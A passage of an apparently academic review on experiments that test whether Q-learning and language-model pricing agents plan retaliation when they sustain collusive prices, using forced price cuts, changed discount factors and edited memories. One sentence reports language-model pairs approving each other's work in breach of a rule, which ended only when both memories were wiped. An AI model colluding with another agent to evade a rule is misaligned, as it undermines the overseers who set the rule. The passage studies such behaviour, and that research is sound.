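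The first model began a price war after a cut from the monopoly price, where the cheating rival had always started. The war cost the firm that made the cut about 3.9 periods' Nash profit, both early and late in the session. When the cut started from 2.00, the model only matched it, and the firm lost 0.74 periods' Nash profit. A fourth model's response depended on the starting price in a similar way.

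The models fought a 20 percent cut from the monopoly price but not from a starting price of 2.00. If they fought to make cutting unprofitable, they should have fought harder at 2.00, where a cut needs more deterrence. The demand formula implies that a 20 percent cut gains 0.094 from 2.00 and only 0.056 from the monopoly price.

A third model's behavior depended on the period number, which appears in the prompt. It fought after cuts in period 3 from either starting price, but in period 51 it followed cuts without fighting. This is harder to interpret. Training sessions lasted 16 periods. Fighting earned more than matching by about one period's Nash profit in the early periods and by 0.2 of a period's Nash profit in period 13, but it earned 0.3 less in the last period, so a planner would also have fought early and stopped near the end of such a session. But the test sessions were much longer,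 and nothing in the prompt gave a reason to treat period 51 as close to the end.

Only the second model retaliated in every situation. A rival lost money against it by cutting its price even 2 percent, although every cut in the model's training had been at least 10 percent. Its retaliation therefore transferred to unfamiliar sizes, but a rule of retaliating after any cut would produce the same result.

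A larger model, Qwen3-4B, produced one case that appears sensitive to size. It matched 10 percent cuts and fought larger ones in every situation that Tran and Yu tried. The 10 percent cut was profitable, so a model trying to deter cuts should have fought it too, rather than treating it as too small to fight. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to fight prices in the range the cheating rival charged during training, about 1.44 to 1.73. A 10 percent cut from 2.00 gives 1.80, which is above that range, while a 20 percent cut gives 1.60, which is within it.

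### Longer deviations

A one-period forced cut tests only one simple plan, in which a firm undercuts once and then returns to its old policy. Den Boer and colleagues note that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin had already criticized using such cuts to infer punishment. Tran and Yu, who also force cuts for only one period, acknowledge that their test could miss a strategy that punishes only persistent cuts.

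Calvano and colleagues also forced cuts that lasted five periods and saw prices follow a similar pattern. A Q-learner with a one-period memory does not track how long a cut has lasted. From the second period on, it looks up its price in a table using its own last price and its rival's, so its response changes only when those prices do.

Some of those rows may be easy to exploit. Suppose two Q-learners rest at 1.78 and one of them has these three entries in its frozen policy:

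- after charging 1.78 against 1.66, charge 1.54;
- after charging 1.54 against 1.66, charge 1.85;
- after charging 1.85 against 1.66, charge 1.85 again.

If the other firm cuts to 1.66 once and then joins the price war, it loses money, because a single period with both firms at 1.54 costs it 0.069 after discounting, more than the 0.029 it gained from the cut. But if it stays at 1.66, it earns 0.352 in the first period, 0.230 in the second and 0.383 in every later one, compared with 0.323 per period at the resting price. Its discounted profit rises by about 16 percent.

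Lopes de Moraes and De Losso searched for the best plan of this kind against every Q-learner they had trained. They froze one agent's policy, which left the other with an ordinary decision problem with 225 situations, and solved that problem exactly. The one-period cut had lost money in nearly all pairs, but the best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, with a median of 16.2 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response to their partner, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

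Calvano and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite, that trained agents leave very little to exploit, "no matter how smart the opponent is". In about half of their sessions, both agents played best responses on path, and the average profit forgone was 0.2 percent.

Both sets of numbers can be right if they measure different things. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier procedure as measuring how much an agent could gain by changing one price and then returning to its own policy, with the 0.2 percent covering only situations that arise on path. The agent in the example could pass that check at its resting price, though a longer plan would earn it 16 percent more.

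A standard result about decision problems shows how small gains of this kind can add up. Let $L(s)$ be the most an agent could gain in situation $s$ by changing its price once and then returning to its old policy. The total gain from a longer plan that passes through situations $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sum_{t \ge 0} \delta^t L(s_t)$$

At a discount factor of 0.95 the weights add to 20, so a total gain of 17.5 percent requires an average $L$ of only about 0.9 percent along the way. Calvano and colleagues report an average $L$ of 0.2 percent on the usual path and 1.8 percent across all situations, so a plan that leaves the usual path could plausibly gain as much as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found.

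This reconciliation depends on their reading of the procedure. Calvano and colleagues say they compared each policy with the best response to the rival's fixed strategy. If they calculated the full best response, half of their sessions were equilibria in which neither agent could gain from any plan of deviation, and the two results conflict. Longer training might then explain part of the difference. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to settle the matter, because some could be equilibria while the others account for the whole average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have released their trained tables, so anyone could apply both calculations to the same agents.

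Frick leaves the same question open for agents with continuous prices. Where learned punishments did not deter a one-period price cut, the cut typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent. This small gain at the resting price does not rule out larger gains that a longer plan could earn at other prices.

An agent with an accurate model of its partner, and enough foresight to use it, would not pass up a sixth of its profit. But a planner that had seen only ordinary play could miss the opportunity too, because its partner's weak responses never occur there. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest calling this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent correctly predicts everything that happens but has wrong expectations about events that never occur.

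In a fairer test, the experimenter could hold a language model's price at 1.66 for three or four periods against a scripted rival with the three entries above, then let the model set its own price again. The model's history would then show the rival retaliating briefly and settling at 1.85 while the model's price was still 1.66. A planner should stay near 1.66. An agent that copies its rival's price would move up to 1.85, and one that had only learned to avoid undercutting would return to 1.78.

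### Choosing sizes that are new

For a Q-learner with 15 prices, hardly any cut is completely new, because random experimentation during training usually covers every price many times. A price between two grid points would not be new to the learner either, because the table has no row for it and the experimenter would have to round it to one of the 15 prices.

One solution is to bar the rival from certain prices during training, then force it to cut to one of them. The agent's rows for those prices still hold their starting values, which can produce a response that looks strategic but was not learned. With the usual starting values, the highest-rated price in every row is about 1.58, so an agent that had settled at 1.78 would respond to an unfamiliar cut by lowering its price 11 percent, almost as much as trained agents do. Repeating the test with different starting values would change the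 response, showing that nothing had carried over from the familiar cuts.

A finer price grid also creates unfamiliar cuts, but it weakens the behavior under study. With 200 prices, the table has 8 million entries, so the two million training periods that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used could update at most a quarter of them. The average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200, so the agents had a much less elevated price to defend.

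Frick's agents use neural networks, and each update also changes the estimates for nearby prices. A cut between two familiar sizes is therefore a weak test, because the network can blend its responses to those sizes. Cuts outside the training range are newer, but a smooth response there could still be extrapolation. The experimenter should therefore choose sizes for which the least punishment needed to deter the cut moves against the trend. Very deep cuts have this property. As the rival's price falls from 1.66 to 1.43, the punishment needed becomes milder.

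With language models, the experimenter usually cannot know which cuts the training text contained, and numbers in the prompt can influence the model's answer. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained versions of their smallest model. Sixteen opened at exactly that price in at least 97 percent of sessions, and none did so without the line. A model can likewise match a rival's cut by copying a number already in the prompt. A good test size is therefore one where the price a planner would choose is not in the prompt and is well away from the rival's last price, any round number and any price the model learned to use as a response.

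Changing the currency unit makes the numbers unfamiliar without altering the economics. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, two of the seven copying pairs that had held a high price no longer did. In the first pair, the models mostly kept their high price and still matched a 10 percent cut in full. The habit of charging 2.00 depended partly on that particular number, but copying worked in any currency. A tenfold rescaling is therefore useful for exposing memorized prices, but not for telling copying from planning.

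For that second purpose, the experimenter can let the model's history fill with cuts from 1.925 to 1.80 and 1.66, then force cuts to 1.90 and 1.50. A model that copies cuts would charge 1.90 and 1.50 in response, while the minimum punishments are 1.79 and 1.66. A planner could reasonably punish more than the minimum, so a harsher response to either cut would be inconclusive. But if the model charged about 1.79 after the small cut and 1.66 after the deep one, its behavior would be hard to explain by copying, a fixed punishment price or current-profit maximization.

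## Changing how much future profit counts

Retaliation lowers profit now but may raise it later, so a planner should stop retaliating once later profit counts for too little, while an agent following a fixed rule will continue. Theory also predicts roughly where the planner should stop, so the experimenter can check the point at which behavior changes as well as the direction of the change.

### Where undercutting starts to pay

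Write $\pi^C$ for a firm's profit when both charge the monopoly price, $\pi^N$ for its profit at the Nash price, and $\pi^D$ for the most it can earn in one period by undercutting a rival at the monopoly price. Against a grim trigger, holding the price is worth $\pi^C/(1-\delta)$, and cutting it is worth $\pi^D + \delta\pi^N/(1-\delta)$. Holding is at least as good if

$$\delta \ \ge\ \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N} = \frac{0.412-0.3375}{0.412-0.223} \approx 0.39$$

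Calvano and colleagues also put the threshold at about 40 percent. Keppo and colleagues derive the same formula for a simpler model in which a cheating firm can only drop to the Nash price. In the standard market, dropping to that price would earn the cheater 0.368 and lower the threshold to 0.21. A cheater who can choose any price would instead cut to 1.66, so the relevant threshold is 0.39.

The threshold depends on the price before the cut and on how long the punishment lasts. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which a price cut does not pay if both firms then charge the Nash price for a while before returning to the old price.

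| Length of punishment | Starting from 1.925 | Starting from 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 2 periods | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 3 periods | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Permanent | 0.39 | 0.24 |

A rival that copies the agent's last price produces no sudden change at all. The best price to settle at against a copier satisfies

$$(p-1)\,\left[1-(1+\delta)\,q\right] = \mu$$

where $q$ is each firm's share of customers when both charge $p$. This is the condition for the Nash price when $\delta$ is 0 and for the monopoly price when $\delta$ is 1. In between, the price falls gradually, from 1.91 at a discount factor of 0.95 to 1.85 at 0.80, 1.71 at 0.50 and 1.56 at 0.20. A planner's reaction to a lower discount factor therefore depends on what kind of rival it believes it is facing.

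### Training new agents to be impatient

Researchers can train new agents at a different discount factor, or they can change how much a trained agent values future profit and observe it before it learns anything new. Only the second experiment resembles outcome devaluation. The first shows how rewards shape behavior, which can happen without any forecasting. For example, a Q-learner trained with a low discount factor gives little weight to the profit it loses in a price war, so it never learns to avoid starting one.

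Calvano and colleagues trained Q-learners at discount factors across the whole range. The average profit index fell smoothly from over 0.80 to 0.16 as the discount factor fell to 0.35. That is close to competition, since the index would be about 0.12 if both agents charged the first available price above the Nash price.

The index falls as the discount factor falls, as theory predicts, but it starts falling earlier than theory predicts, well before the discount factor reaches 0.39. Even at 0.35, a grim trigger could still support a price of about 1.88, which would give the firms 99 percent of the gain from monopoly pricing. Q-learners' price wars are shorter and milder than a grim trigger's punishment, so they stop deterring price cuts at a higher discount factor than a grim trigger would. This may explain part of the early fall.

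Below 0.35 the index rises again slightly, although agents that discount the future more heavily should find it harder to sustain high prices. Calvano and colleagues believe that the discount factor also changes how fast the agents learn. A settled Q-table entry equals $\pi/(1-\delta)$, and each update adds $\alpha\pi$ of new profit to it, so new information has a relative weight of $\alpha(1-\delta)$. With a learning rate of 0.15, this weight is 0.0075 at a discount factor of 0.95, 0.0975 at 0.35 and 0.15 at zero. An agent with a low discount factor therefore forgets faster, and it keeps overwriting what it has learned with noise while its rival is still experimenting heavily. The index also drops when the discount factor gets very close to 1, a known weakness of Q-learning.

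An experimenter could try to remove this confound by lowering the learning rate along with the discount factor. The learning rate would have to be about 0.012 to keep the weight at 0.0075 when the discount factor is 0.35. But at that rate, each entry's starting value would still have 79 percent of the weight after the 20 or so random visits the entry receives, instead of 3 or 4 percent. Each entry would need about 280 visits to bring that share down to 3 or 4 percent, so the experimenter would have to lengthen the exploration phase as well.

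Starting values can completely hide the effect of the discount factor. In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues used the market in which the cheaper firm takes every customer, where a grim trigger needs a discount factor of about one half. Agents that explored at random priced competitively when impatient, but their prices rose with the discount factor, and patient agents earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit. Agents with optimistic starting values charged high prices even when the discount factor was close to zero, as John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had found before. When Calvano and colleagues forced price cuts, the patient agents that explored at random punished the cuts, but the impatient agents with optimistic starting values did not.

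Tran and Yu simulated a trading market in which traders collude by holding back their orders. On an index that is 0 under competition and 1 for a cartel, patient Q-learners scored 0.86, and Q-learners with no concern for the future scored even higher, at 1.24. Random noise had made some aggressive orders look bad, so the agents had stopped trying them.

### Language models trained without a future

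Tran and Yu trained agents in the pricing game with and without credit for later profit. Unlike patient Q-learners, Q-learners with a discount factor of zero showed no clear response to a forced price change. They lowered their price by 0.23 per unit of a forced cut, with a margin of error of 0.41, and raised it by 0.09 per unit of a forced rise.

For the small language models, the effect of the discount factor depended on the training partner. When each model trained against a copy of itself, one with a discount factor of 0.9 learned to price 0.50 above cost, and one with a discount factor of zero learned to price 0.47 above cost. Both barely responded to a 10 percent price cut. Neither copy ever punished the other during training, so even the model with the higher discount factor could not learn about retaliation.

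Against tit-for-tat, the patient model ended training at a price index of 1.01 and the impatient one at 0.02. Against the rival that cheated repeatedly, the patient model learned to match price cuts, while the impatient one settled near the Nash price. To test whether the models responded differently to a cut only because they were charging different prices, Tran and Yu held the impatient model at the patient model's high price and forced the rival to cut its price. The impatient model lowered its price by 0.11 for each unit of the rival's cut, compared with 1.00 for the patient model.

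This is good evidence that later profit taught the model to match cuts, but not that the model weighs later profit when it sets a price. After a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained against tit-for-tat, its patient version had a price index of 0.85 and its impatient version −0.02. When each version then played a copy of itself, prices fell below the Nash price, to indices of −1.38 and −0.99 respectively. Both versions had learned to charge a few cents less than the rival's last price, so prices kept falling when two copies played each other. A planner that valued later profit would have seen prices falling and stopped undercutting.

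### Changing the objective after training

An agent with a frozen Q-table cannot pass this kind of test. Turning learning back on creates a worse problem, because the agent can then seem to pass.

In the earlier example, a Q-learner had stored a value of 6.75 for holding the monopoly price and 6.73 for cutting to 1.66. Suppose the experimenter lowers the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.50. The agent holds its price for one more period, and the new estimate is 0.3375 + 0.50 × 6.75 = 3.71, which lowers the stored value of holding to 6.29. Cutting now has the highest value, so the agent undercuts in the next period, as an impatient planner would, but only because cutting was its second choice. If its second choice had been 1.97, it would have raised its price. All its stored values are now far too high for the new discount factor, so it abandons one price after another as updates lower their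 values, like an agent with optimistic starting values.

Language models make a real test possible because an experimenter can change their goal by rewriting one sentence of the prompt, leaving the weights, the price history and the notes untouched. But most existing studies give the model its instruction at the start of the session. By the time prices settle, patient and impatient agents have different histories, so their later behavior reflects both the instruction and the history it produced.

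### Patient and impatient prompts

Keppo and colleagues wrote the discount factor into the prompt of their DeepSeek-R1 agents and asked them to maximize discounted profit. They ran ten sessions for each pairing. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, 22 percent above the Nash price. Two agents with a discount factor of zero settled at 1.47, almost exactly the Nash price. Mixed pairs averaged 1.62, 10 percent above the Nash price.

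A patient firm can raise both prices without any threat, so the mixed result need not reflect weakened collusion, as Keppo and colleagues interpret it. If the rival maximizes current profit, it responds to a price rise by raising its own price by a smaller amount. Under the demand formula, the patient firm earns the most by holding its price at about 1.64. The rival then charges about 1.55, and the two prices average 8 percent above the Nash price. In the mixed session that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. The patient agent's price is close to what a good forecaster would charge, although the agent wrote that it was trying to avoid a price war.

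A second model, GPT-5-mini, reacted much more strongly to the same change, in a way that is hard to explain as profit calculation. In five sessions per pairing, patient pairs averaged a price of 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and impatient pairs averaged 1.05, barely above cost. Two firms at 2.31 each earn 0.239 per period, far less than the 0.3375 they would earn at the monopoly price. Two firms at 1.05 each earn about a tenth of the Nash profit, and either could more than triple its current profit by raising its price to 1.33, as an agent maximizing only current profit should have done.

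The mixed pairs of GPT-5-mini settled at about 2.00. Sessions ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, so the impatient agent was also charging roughly 2.00. Its best response was about 1.69, which would have earned it some 30 percent more. Under the same instruction, then, the impatient agent charged 1.05 against one rival and about 2.00 against another, and neither price maximized current profit. Its rival's pricing seems to have influenced it more than its own goal did.

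Tran and Yu used a blunter instruction, telling agents that "profit in future periods does not count toward your goal." It made little difference for most open models. The price index went from 1.86 to 2.16 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.75 to 0.69 for Mistral-7B and from 0.96 to 0.90 for Qwen3-32B, and all of these changes were within the margins of error. The index for OLMo-2-13B fell clearly, from 0.26 to −0.54, but its profit also fell, from 78 percent of the Nash profit to 25 percent, even though the instruction left current profit as its only goal.

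GPT-5.2 responded much as theory predicts. With the current-profit goal, its price index was 0.01, and it mentioned price wars or retaliation in 2 percent of its responses, compared with 46 percent under the usual goal. The current-profit goal had also stopped it from fully matching price cuts.

Tran and Yu then came close to a devaluation test. To find out whether high prices or the agent's written matching rule would produce matching even without a goal of future profit, they rebuilt a cartel-like session of GPT-5.2 and repeated the forced cuts there with the current-profit version. The rival now followed only as far as its best response. This is the best evidence so far that a prompted model's retaliation depends on the value of future profit and is not just a habit attached to high prices. But it comes from four forced cuts in one session, and the change in the goal was the largest possible.

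### A weak instruction to discount

Fish and colleagues tried a milder change by rewording the long-run goal in the prompt that mentions undercutting. The new version still asked for profit across many periods, but added that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later." They had reason to expect lower prices, because Feinberg and Husted had found in 1993 that people in a pricing experiment collude less when they discount the future more. But the average price across 12 sessions was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 under the original prompt.

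The agents' plans also mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Fish and colleagues speculate that bringing up the future, even to play it down, made the model attend to it more.

The unchanged price is weak evidence about whether the model was planning. A firm prefers profit sooner whether its discount factor is 0.99 or 0.10, and high prices can survive at any discount factor above about 0.4 if the punishment is severe enough. A planner could therefore follow the new instruction exactly and still charge 1.69. Like a rat that has eaten only a few pellets before the test, the model had little reason to change its behavior.

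### Whether "long-term" simply goes with high prices

A model's training data may include many texts that link long-term thinking with stable, high prices and short-term thinking with aggressive discounts. The model could then raise or lower its price to suit the wording of its goal without calculating what any price would earn. One of Keppo and colleagues' patient agents wrote that "the discount factor of 0.95 stresses future gains", which treats the number more as a general cue to value the future than as a quantity.

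GPT-5-mini fits this account well. A planner has no reason to price above the monopoly level when it becomes patient, or down at cost when it becomes impatient, but a model that associates patience with high prices could easily overshoot in both directions. Keppo and colleagues also told patient pairs of GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The pairs' price fell to 1.04, almost the same as the impatient pairs' price, although the discount factor was still 0.95.

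GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 are harder to explain this way, because a vague link between short-term goals and low prices would not lead so precisely to the Nash price. These models probably do estimate what maximizes current profit. But the test also needs to show that they calculate when their goal covers many periods, and a model that calculates carefully for one period could fall back on general advice about stability for many. An agent that keeps choosing its best response to the rival's last price will also reach the Nash price without forecasting retaliation.

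A model must be able to find its best response before it can react sensibly to a current-profit goal. Tran and Yu tested this ability by pairing models with a rival fixed at the monopoly price, where the best response is a price of 1.66. The open model gpt-oss-20b found this price and earned all of the available profit. Qwen3-32B earned only 68 percent of it and matched the rival's price in many sessions. Qwen3-32B's failure to react to the current-profit goal may therefore reflect a poor grasp of demand, so it is weak evidence of how the model weighs future profit.

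### A finer test

Most comparisons so far are between a discount factor near 1 and one of zero, so an agent with any tendency to price lower when the future matters less would produce the right result. A better test would use discount factors close to a predicted threshold, and would also move the threshold while keeping the discount factor fixed.

At a discount factor of 0.50, for instance, a planner should undercut a scripted rival that punishes for one period but not one that punishes forever. Against the first, cutting from the monopoly price every other period earns about 3 percent more than holding it, while a single cut against the second loses about 6 percent. A model that reacts only to the words "discount factor 0.50" would treat both rivals alike. The experimenter could state the rival's rule in the prompt to test planning alone, or let the model infer the rule from a history of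 forced cuts to test opponent modeling as well.

In Keppo and colleagues' model, a firm detects a rival's price cut only some of the time, which suggests another way to move the threshold. If a grim-trigger rival notices a cut with probability one half, the threshold in the standard market rises from 0.39 to 0.56. A planner with a discount factor of 0.50 should then start to undercut, even though its patience has not changed.

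The prompt can also be worded so that a long horizon comes with a low discount factor. Suppose the prompt states that firms set prices and collect profits once every 15 years, and that money earns 10 percent a year. The discount factor is then $1/1.1^{15}$, or 0.24, and a planner should undercut even a grim trigger. If firms set prices weekly at the same interest rate, the discount factor is 0.998 and the planner should keep its price high. A model that associates long horizons with high prices would be more likely to price high in the 15-year case and undercut in the weekly one.

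In each case, the experimenter should let prices settle under the old goal, clone the market, change the goal in one copy and compare the first prices that follow. Later prices are less informative because the model has new profit data by then. Only one agent's goal should change, and the prompt should tell that agent that its rival's goal is the same as before. An agent that stops valuing future profit should then charge 1.66 against a rival at the monopoly price. If it believed that its rival had become impatient too, it might go straight to the Nash price, and the experimenter could mistake the drop for a price war.

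Stating a discount factor has no real consequences for the model, but a random ending does because the session can actually stop. If every period has a probability $\delta$ of leading to another, next period's profit is worth $\delta$ times as much in expectation. Pedro Dal Bó (2005) used this method in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, with people playing a prisoner's dilemma. In some games, play continued after each round with a probability of one half or three quarters, for an average of two or four rounds. In others, the players knew that there would be exactly two or four rounds. People cooperated more when continuation was more likely, and more under a random ending than in a fixed game of the same average length. The comparison separates the effect of a game's length from the effect of the chance of further rounds, and a pricing experiment could copy it directly. Individual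 people are a less reliable standard, since hardly any of the players in Duffy and colleagues' experiment followed the theoretical threshold in every game.

A known end date gives the most precise prediction. Against a rival that punishes a cut in the following period, a planner that weights all remaining periods equally should hold the monopoly price until the last period and then cut to 1.66. If it cut one period earlier, it would gain 0.074 and then earn 0.223 in the last period instead of 0.412. But textbooks often advise defecting in the last round, so a model could do so without any calculation. To distinguish the two, the experimenter can use a rival that takes two periods to react. A planner should then cut in each of the last two periods, while a model repeating the textbook advice would still cut only in the last.

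## Erasing or rewriting the agent's memory

Editing an agent's memory tests the belief behind its retaliation, whereas changing the discount factor tests whether it retaliates for the sake of later profit. If an agent fights price cuts because its rival has backed down before, it should stop when the experimenter replaces the evidence of the rival backing down with evidence that the rival never does.

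### Three kinds of memory

Researchers use "memory" for three things in a pricing agent. One is the record of recent prices that the agent sees when it chooses its own price. Another is whatever training stored in the Q-table or the model's weights. The third is notes that a language model may have written in earlier periods.

Hiding the latest prices from an agent reveals little about whether it models its opponent. If the experimenter forces a rival's price down from 1.78 to 1.60 but shows a Q-learner a price of 1.78, the Q-learner keeps charging 1.78. A planner would do the same, because no agent can respond to a cut it doesn't know about. Hiding older prices is more useful, because it doesn't affect a rule that uses only last period's prices.

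Erasing what an agent learned in training can show that a behavior came from training. Before training, the smallest model that Tran and Yu used had a price index of 13.1, equivalent to a price of about 7.40, and ignored forced price cuts. It learned to match cuts only when it trained against the cheating rival. This comparison doesn't show whether the model learned a rule for matching cuts or learned to forecast its rival's behavior.

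Erasing an agent's entire memory also removes knowledge unrelated to retaliation. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports a small pricing pilot with the language model GPT-6-Luna. In three of five markets, both firms settled at prices in a broad band around the monopoly price. They stayed in that band for all 30 periods that followed, but for only 9 of 30 when a fresh copy without memory replaced one firm, and for 1 of 30 when fresh copies replaced both. The fresh firms had opened near the price ceiling in their prompt, well above the monopoly price, so the drop may not mean that collusion ended. They lacked their predecessors' information about customers as well as about each other.

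In Cahyono's main experiment, which did not involve pricing, pairs of language models had come to approve each other's work in breach of a rule. Wiping both agents' memories ended this in all three models, but removing only one part of the memory let it continue in eight of nine cases. Deleting a pricing agent's notes but not its price history may likewise leave the relevant information in place.

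### Agents that cannot see their rival

Q-learners that see no past prices cannot reward or punish rivals. The memoryless agents that Calvano and colleagues tested charged barely more than cost if they explored at random, and high prices if they started with optimistic values. When the randomly exploring agents could choose from 100 prices instead of 15, their prices were almost indistinguishable from cost. Among agents that explored at random, only those that could see last period's prices and gave enough weight to the future charged high prices.

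Calvano and colleagues also describe work by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza in which memoryless agents in a prisoner's dilemma alternate between cooperating and defecting. The alternation can happen because each agent updates only the value of the action it has just taken, and it stops when the agents explore more.

An agent can also sustain high prices if it remembers only its own past prices. When Eschenbaum and colleagues varied the unit cost from 1.0 to 1.7, Q-learners whose memory held only their own last price earned high profits in the higher-cost markets and kept those profits against unfamiliar rivals.

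Most of this robustness is guaranteed by the design. The frozen policy of such an agent is $p_t = f(p_{t-1})$, which depends only on its own previous price, so from a given starting price the agent charges the same sequence of prices against any rival, without needing any skill at handling new ones. Because neither agent responds to the other's price, neither can punish the other for undercutting, so something else must have stopped them from undercutting during training.

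### Agents that punish themselves

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found one such mechanism by letting Q-learners see only their own last price, in a market with five available prices and nearly identical products ($\mu = 0.05$ instead of 0.25). Across 100 simulations, average prices were closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. Courthoud then forced one agent to undercut for a single period. The rival could not see the cut and kept its price. The agent that had undercut lowered its price further, lost profit for a few periods, and then returned to the high price.

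An example with invented prices shows how this can deter undercutting. Suppose two firms charge 1.90 and each earn 0.421 under the standard demand formula with $\mu = 0.05$. One firm's agent cuts its price to 1.70, takes nearly the whole market and earns 0.686. In its table, the highest-rated price after charging 1.70 is 1.10, so it charges that in the next period and earns only 0.100 before going back to 1.90. The agent gains 0.264 from the cut and then loses 0.305 after discounting, so it learns not to cut even though its rival never reacted.

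The agent would earn 63 percent more per period if it stayed at 1.70 instead of 1.90. To start learning this, it must try 1.70 twice in a row. After a million periods, when the agent still explores about 2 percent of the time, random exploration produces that sequence about once in 75,000 periods. Courthoud argues that the high prices survive because both agents stop exploring at the same time. When Courthoud froze one agent and restarted exploration for the other, the relearning agent found a more profitable strategy. The same happened with ordinary Q-learners that see both prices. When the rival always charged the Nash price, the relearning agent found no better strategy.

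Self-punishment is harder in the standard market. An agent that charges the lowest available price, 1.43, against a rival at 1.78 still earns 0.319, almost as much as the 0.323 it would earn by staying at 1.78. This may help explain why Eschenbaum and colleagues found high profits mainly in higher-cost markets. They used the same 20 prices at every cost level, so at a cost of 1.70 the five lowest prices were below cost, and an agent could lose a lot by charging them.

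Self-punishment also complicates the forced price cut test, because an agent can lose money after a cut through its own later prices. The experimenter can correct for this by holding the agent at its old price after the cut, so that only the rival's response can reduce its profit. The problem also affected language models in the cartel-like session that Tran and Yu rebuilt, where a forced cut cost the cutting agent 0.28 of a period's Nash profit under GPT-5.2's usual goal. Under the current-profit goal, the rival responded much less, but the cut still cost 0.29, which Tran and Yu attribute to changes in the cutting agent's own later prices.

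### Why conditioning on the rival is a poor sign of collusion

Courthoud was responding to the economist Joseph Harrington, who suggested in 2018 that, in a market as simple as this one, the law should prohibit pricing algorithms that condition on a rival's past prices. Harrington did not recommend the rule for real markets.

Such a rule would miss the self-punishing agents, which never see a rival's price. It would also catch harmless agents, such as firms that maximize only current profit and use a rival's last price to guess the next one. Two such firms end up at the Nash price. Nor does an agent that sees its rival's prices necessarily respond to them. The models that Tran and Yu trained against tit-for-tat can see every price their copies charge, yet they keep their own price at twice their cost and ignore price cuts.

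Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for deviating. The self-punishing agents fit this definition, as Courthoud notes, but nobody enforces their high price. A firm that overrode its program and kept undercutting could take its rival's customers indefinitely.

Hiding the rival's prices from a language model is not enough, because the model can infer them from its own prices and sales. Under the standard demand formula, if a firm charges 1.60 and serves 59 percent of customers, its rival must be charging 1.78. The experimenter would have to hide sales and profit as well, but then the model could not learn how customers respond to prices. It is usually better to leave the whole record visible and change the rival's behavior in it.

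### Two histories with the same ending

The most informative memory test compares an agent's responses to two histories that end with the same prices but differ in their earlier evidence about whether the rival backs down when punished. A rule that uses only the last prices must respond the same way to both, while an agent that models its opponent should respond differently.

For example, each history could contain six episodes in which the rival cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66. In the next period, the agent fights three of the cuts by charging 1.40 and accepts the other three by charging its best response of 1.55. It then returns to 1.925. The histories differ only in what the rival does next.

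| Agent's response to the cut | Rival's next move where fighting works | Rival's next move where fighting fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fights at 1.40 | Returns to 1.925 at once | Stays at 1.66 for four more periods |
| Accepts at 1.55 | Stays at 1.66 for four more periods | Returns to 1.925 at once |

Both histories end with ten quiet periods at 1.925 and a new cut to 1.66. The experimenter then records the agent's next price.

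In every period, the agent's own price is the same in both histories. The rival charges 1.66 in 24 periods of the six episodes in both, and each pair of prices appears as often in one history as in the other, so the agent's total profit is also the same. An agent that only counts how often its rival charges each price, as in fictitious play, would therefore treat the two histories alike. The histories differ only in how the rival behaved after each of the agent's responses, which is what an opponent model needs to capture.

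Under the demand formula, fighting earns the agent 0.027 less than accepting in the first period. If fighting brings the rival back four periods sooner, the agent gains about 0.118 after discounting. A planner that uses the record should therefore fight if fighting has worked before and accept if it has failed. The two responses differ by 0.15. If prices vary between samples with a standard deviation of 0.10, seven samples from each history should be enough to detect the difference. The experimenter should also repeat the test with the episodes in different orders, so that the result does not depend on one order.

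The rest of the prompt must match the edited prices, so the experimenter has to recalculate the agent's sales and profit for each one. The notes should be blank or identical.

The experimenter can ask the model, in separate copies, how its rival would react to prices of 1.40 and 1.55. If the forecasts differ between the histories but the prices do not, the model detected the evidence but did not use it to set its price. If neither differs, the model may have missed the evidence, and a history with more episodes would be a fairer test.

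### Longer rules and repeated patterns

If the agent responds differently to the two histories, it isn't following a rule based only on the last prices, but it may be following one that uses older history. Such a rule can be simple. An agent that follows "fight if fighting worked last time" would pass the test, and it has to remember only one fact. It wouldn't need a complete lookup table, which would have 11 million rows for three periods of prices and more than $10^{23}$ for ten, far too many for training to fill.

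To exclude the simple rule of fighting only if the last fight worked, the experimenter can make the last fight differ from the earlier ones. In one history, the first five fights bring the rival back early and the sixth fails. In another, the first five fail and the sixth succeeds. Accepting never brings the rival back early in either history. A forecaster that weighs all six fights equally should fight after the first history and accept after the second, while the simple rule does the reverse. Behavior that fits the simple rule would not prove that the agent lacks an opponent model, because a forecaster that expects rivals to change suddenly might reasonably give the last fight extra weight.

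A language model's notes can also extend a rule's memory. One of the GPT-5.2 plans that Tran and Yu collected matches a rival's price cut and then sets a counter named "cut_cooldown" to 5. The counter can keep affecting the agent's price after the cut has disappeared from the latest prices, so the notes must be the same in both histories.

Language models may also continue a pattern in their prompt or copy a number from it. If a low price followed every earlier cut in the record, another low price is the obvious continuation, whatever the rival did afterwards. When Tran and Yu showed 19 trained models a reference price, 12 kept charging it instead of the price they had learned. The matched histories limit this problem because both contain the same past responses by the agent and the same numbers to copy. Ending both with a cut to 1.70, which appears nowhere else in the record, would make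 it harder for the model to repeat an earlier sequence.

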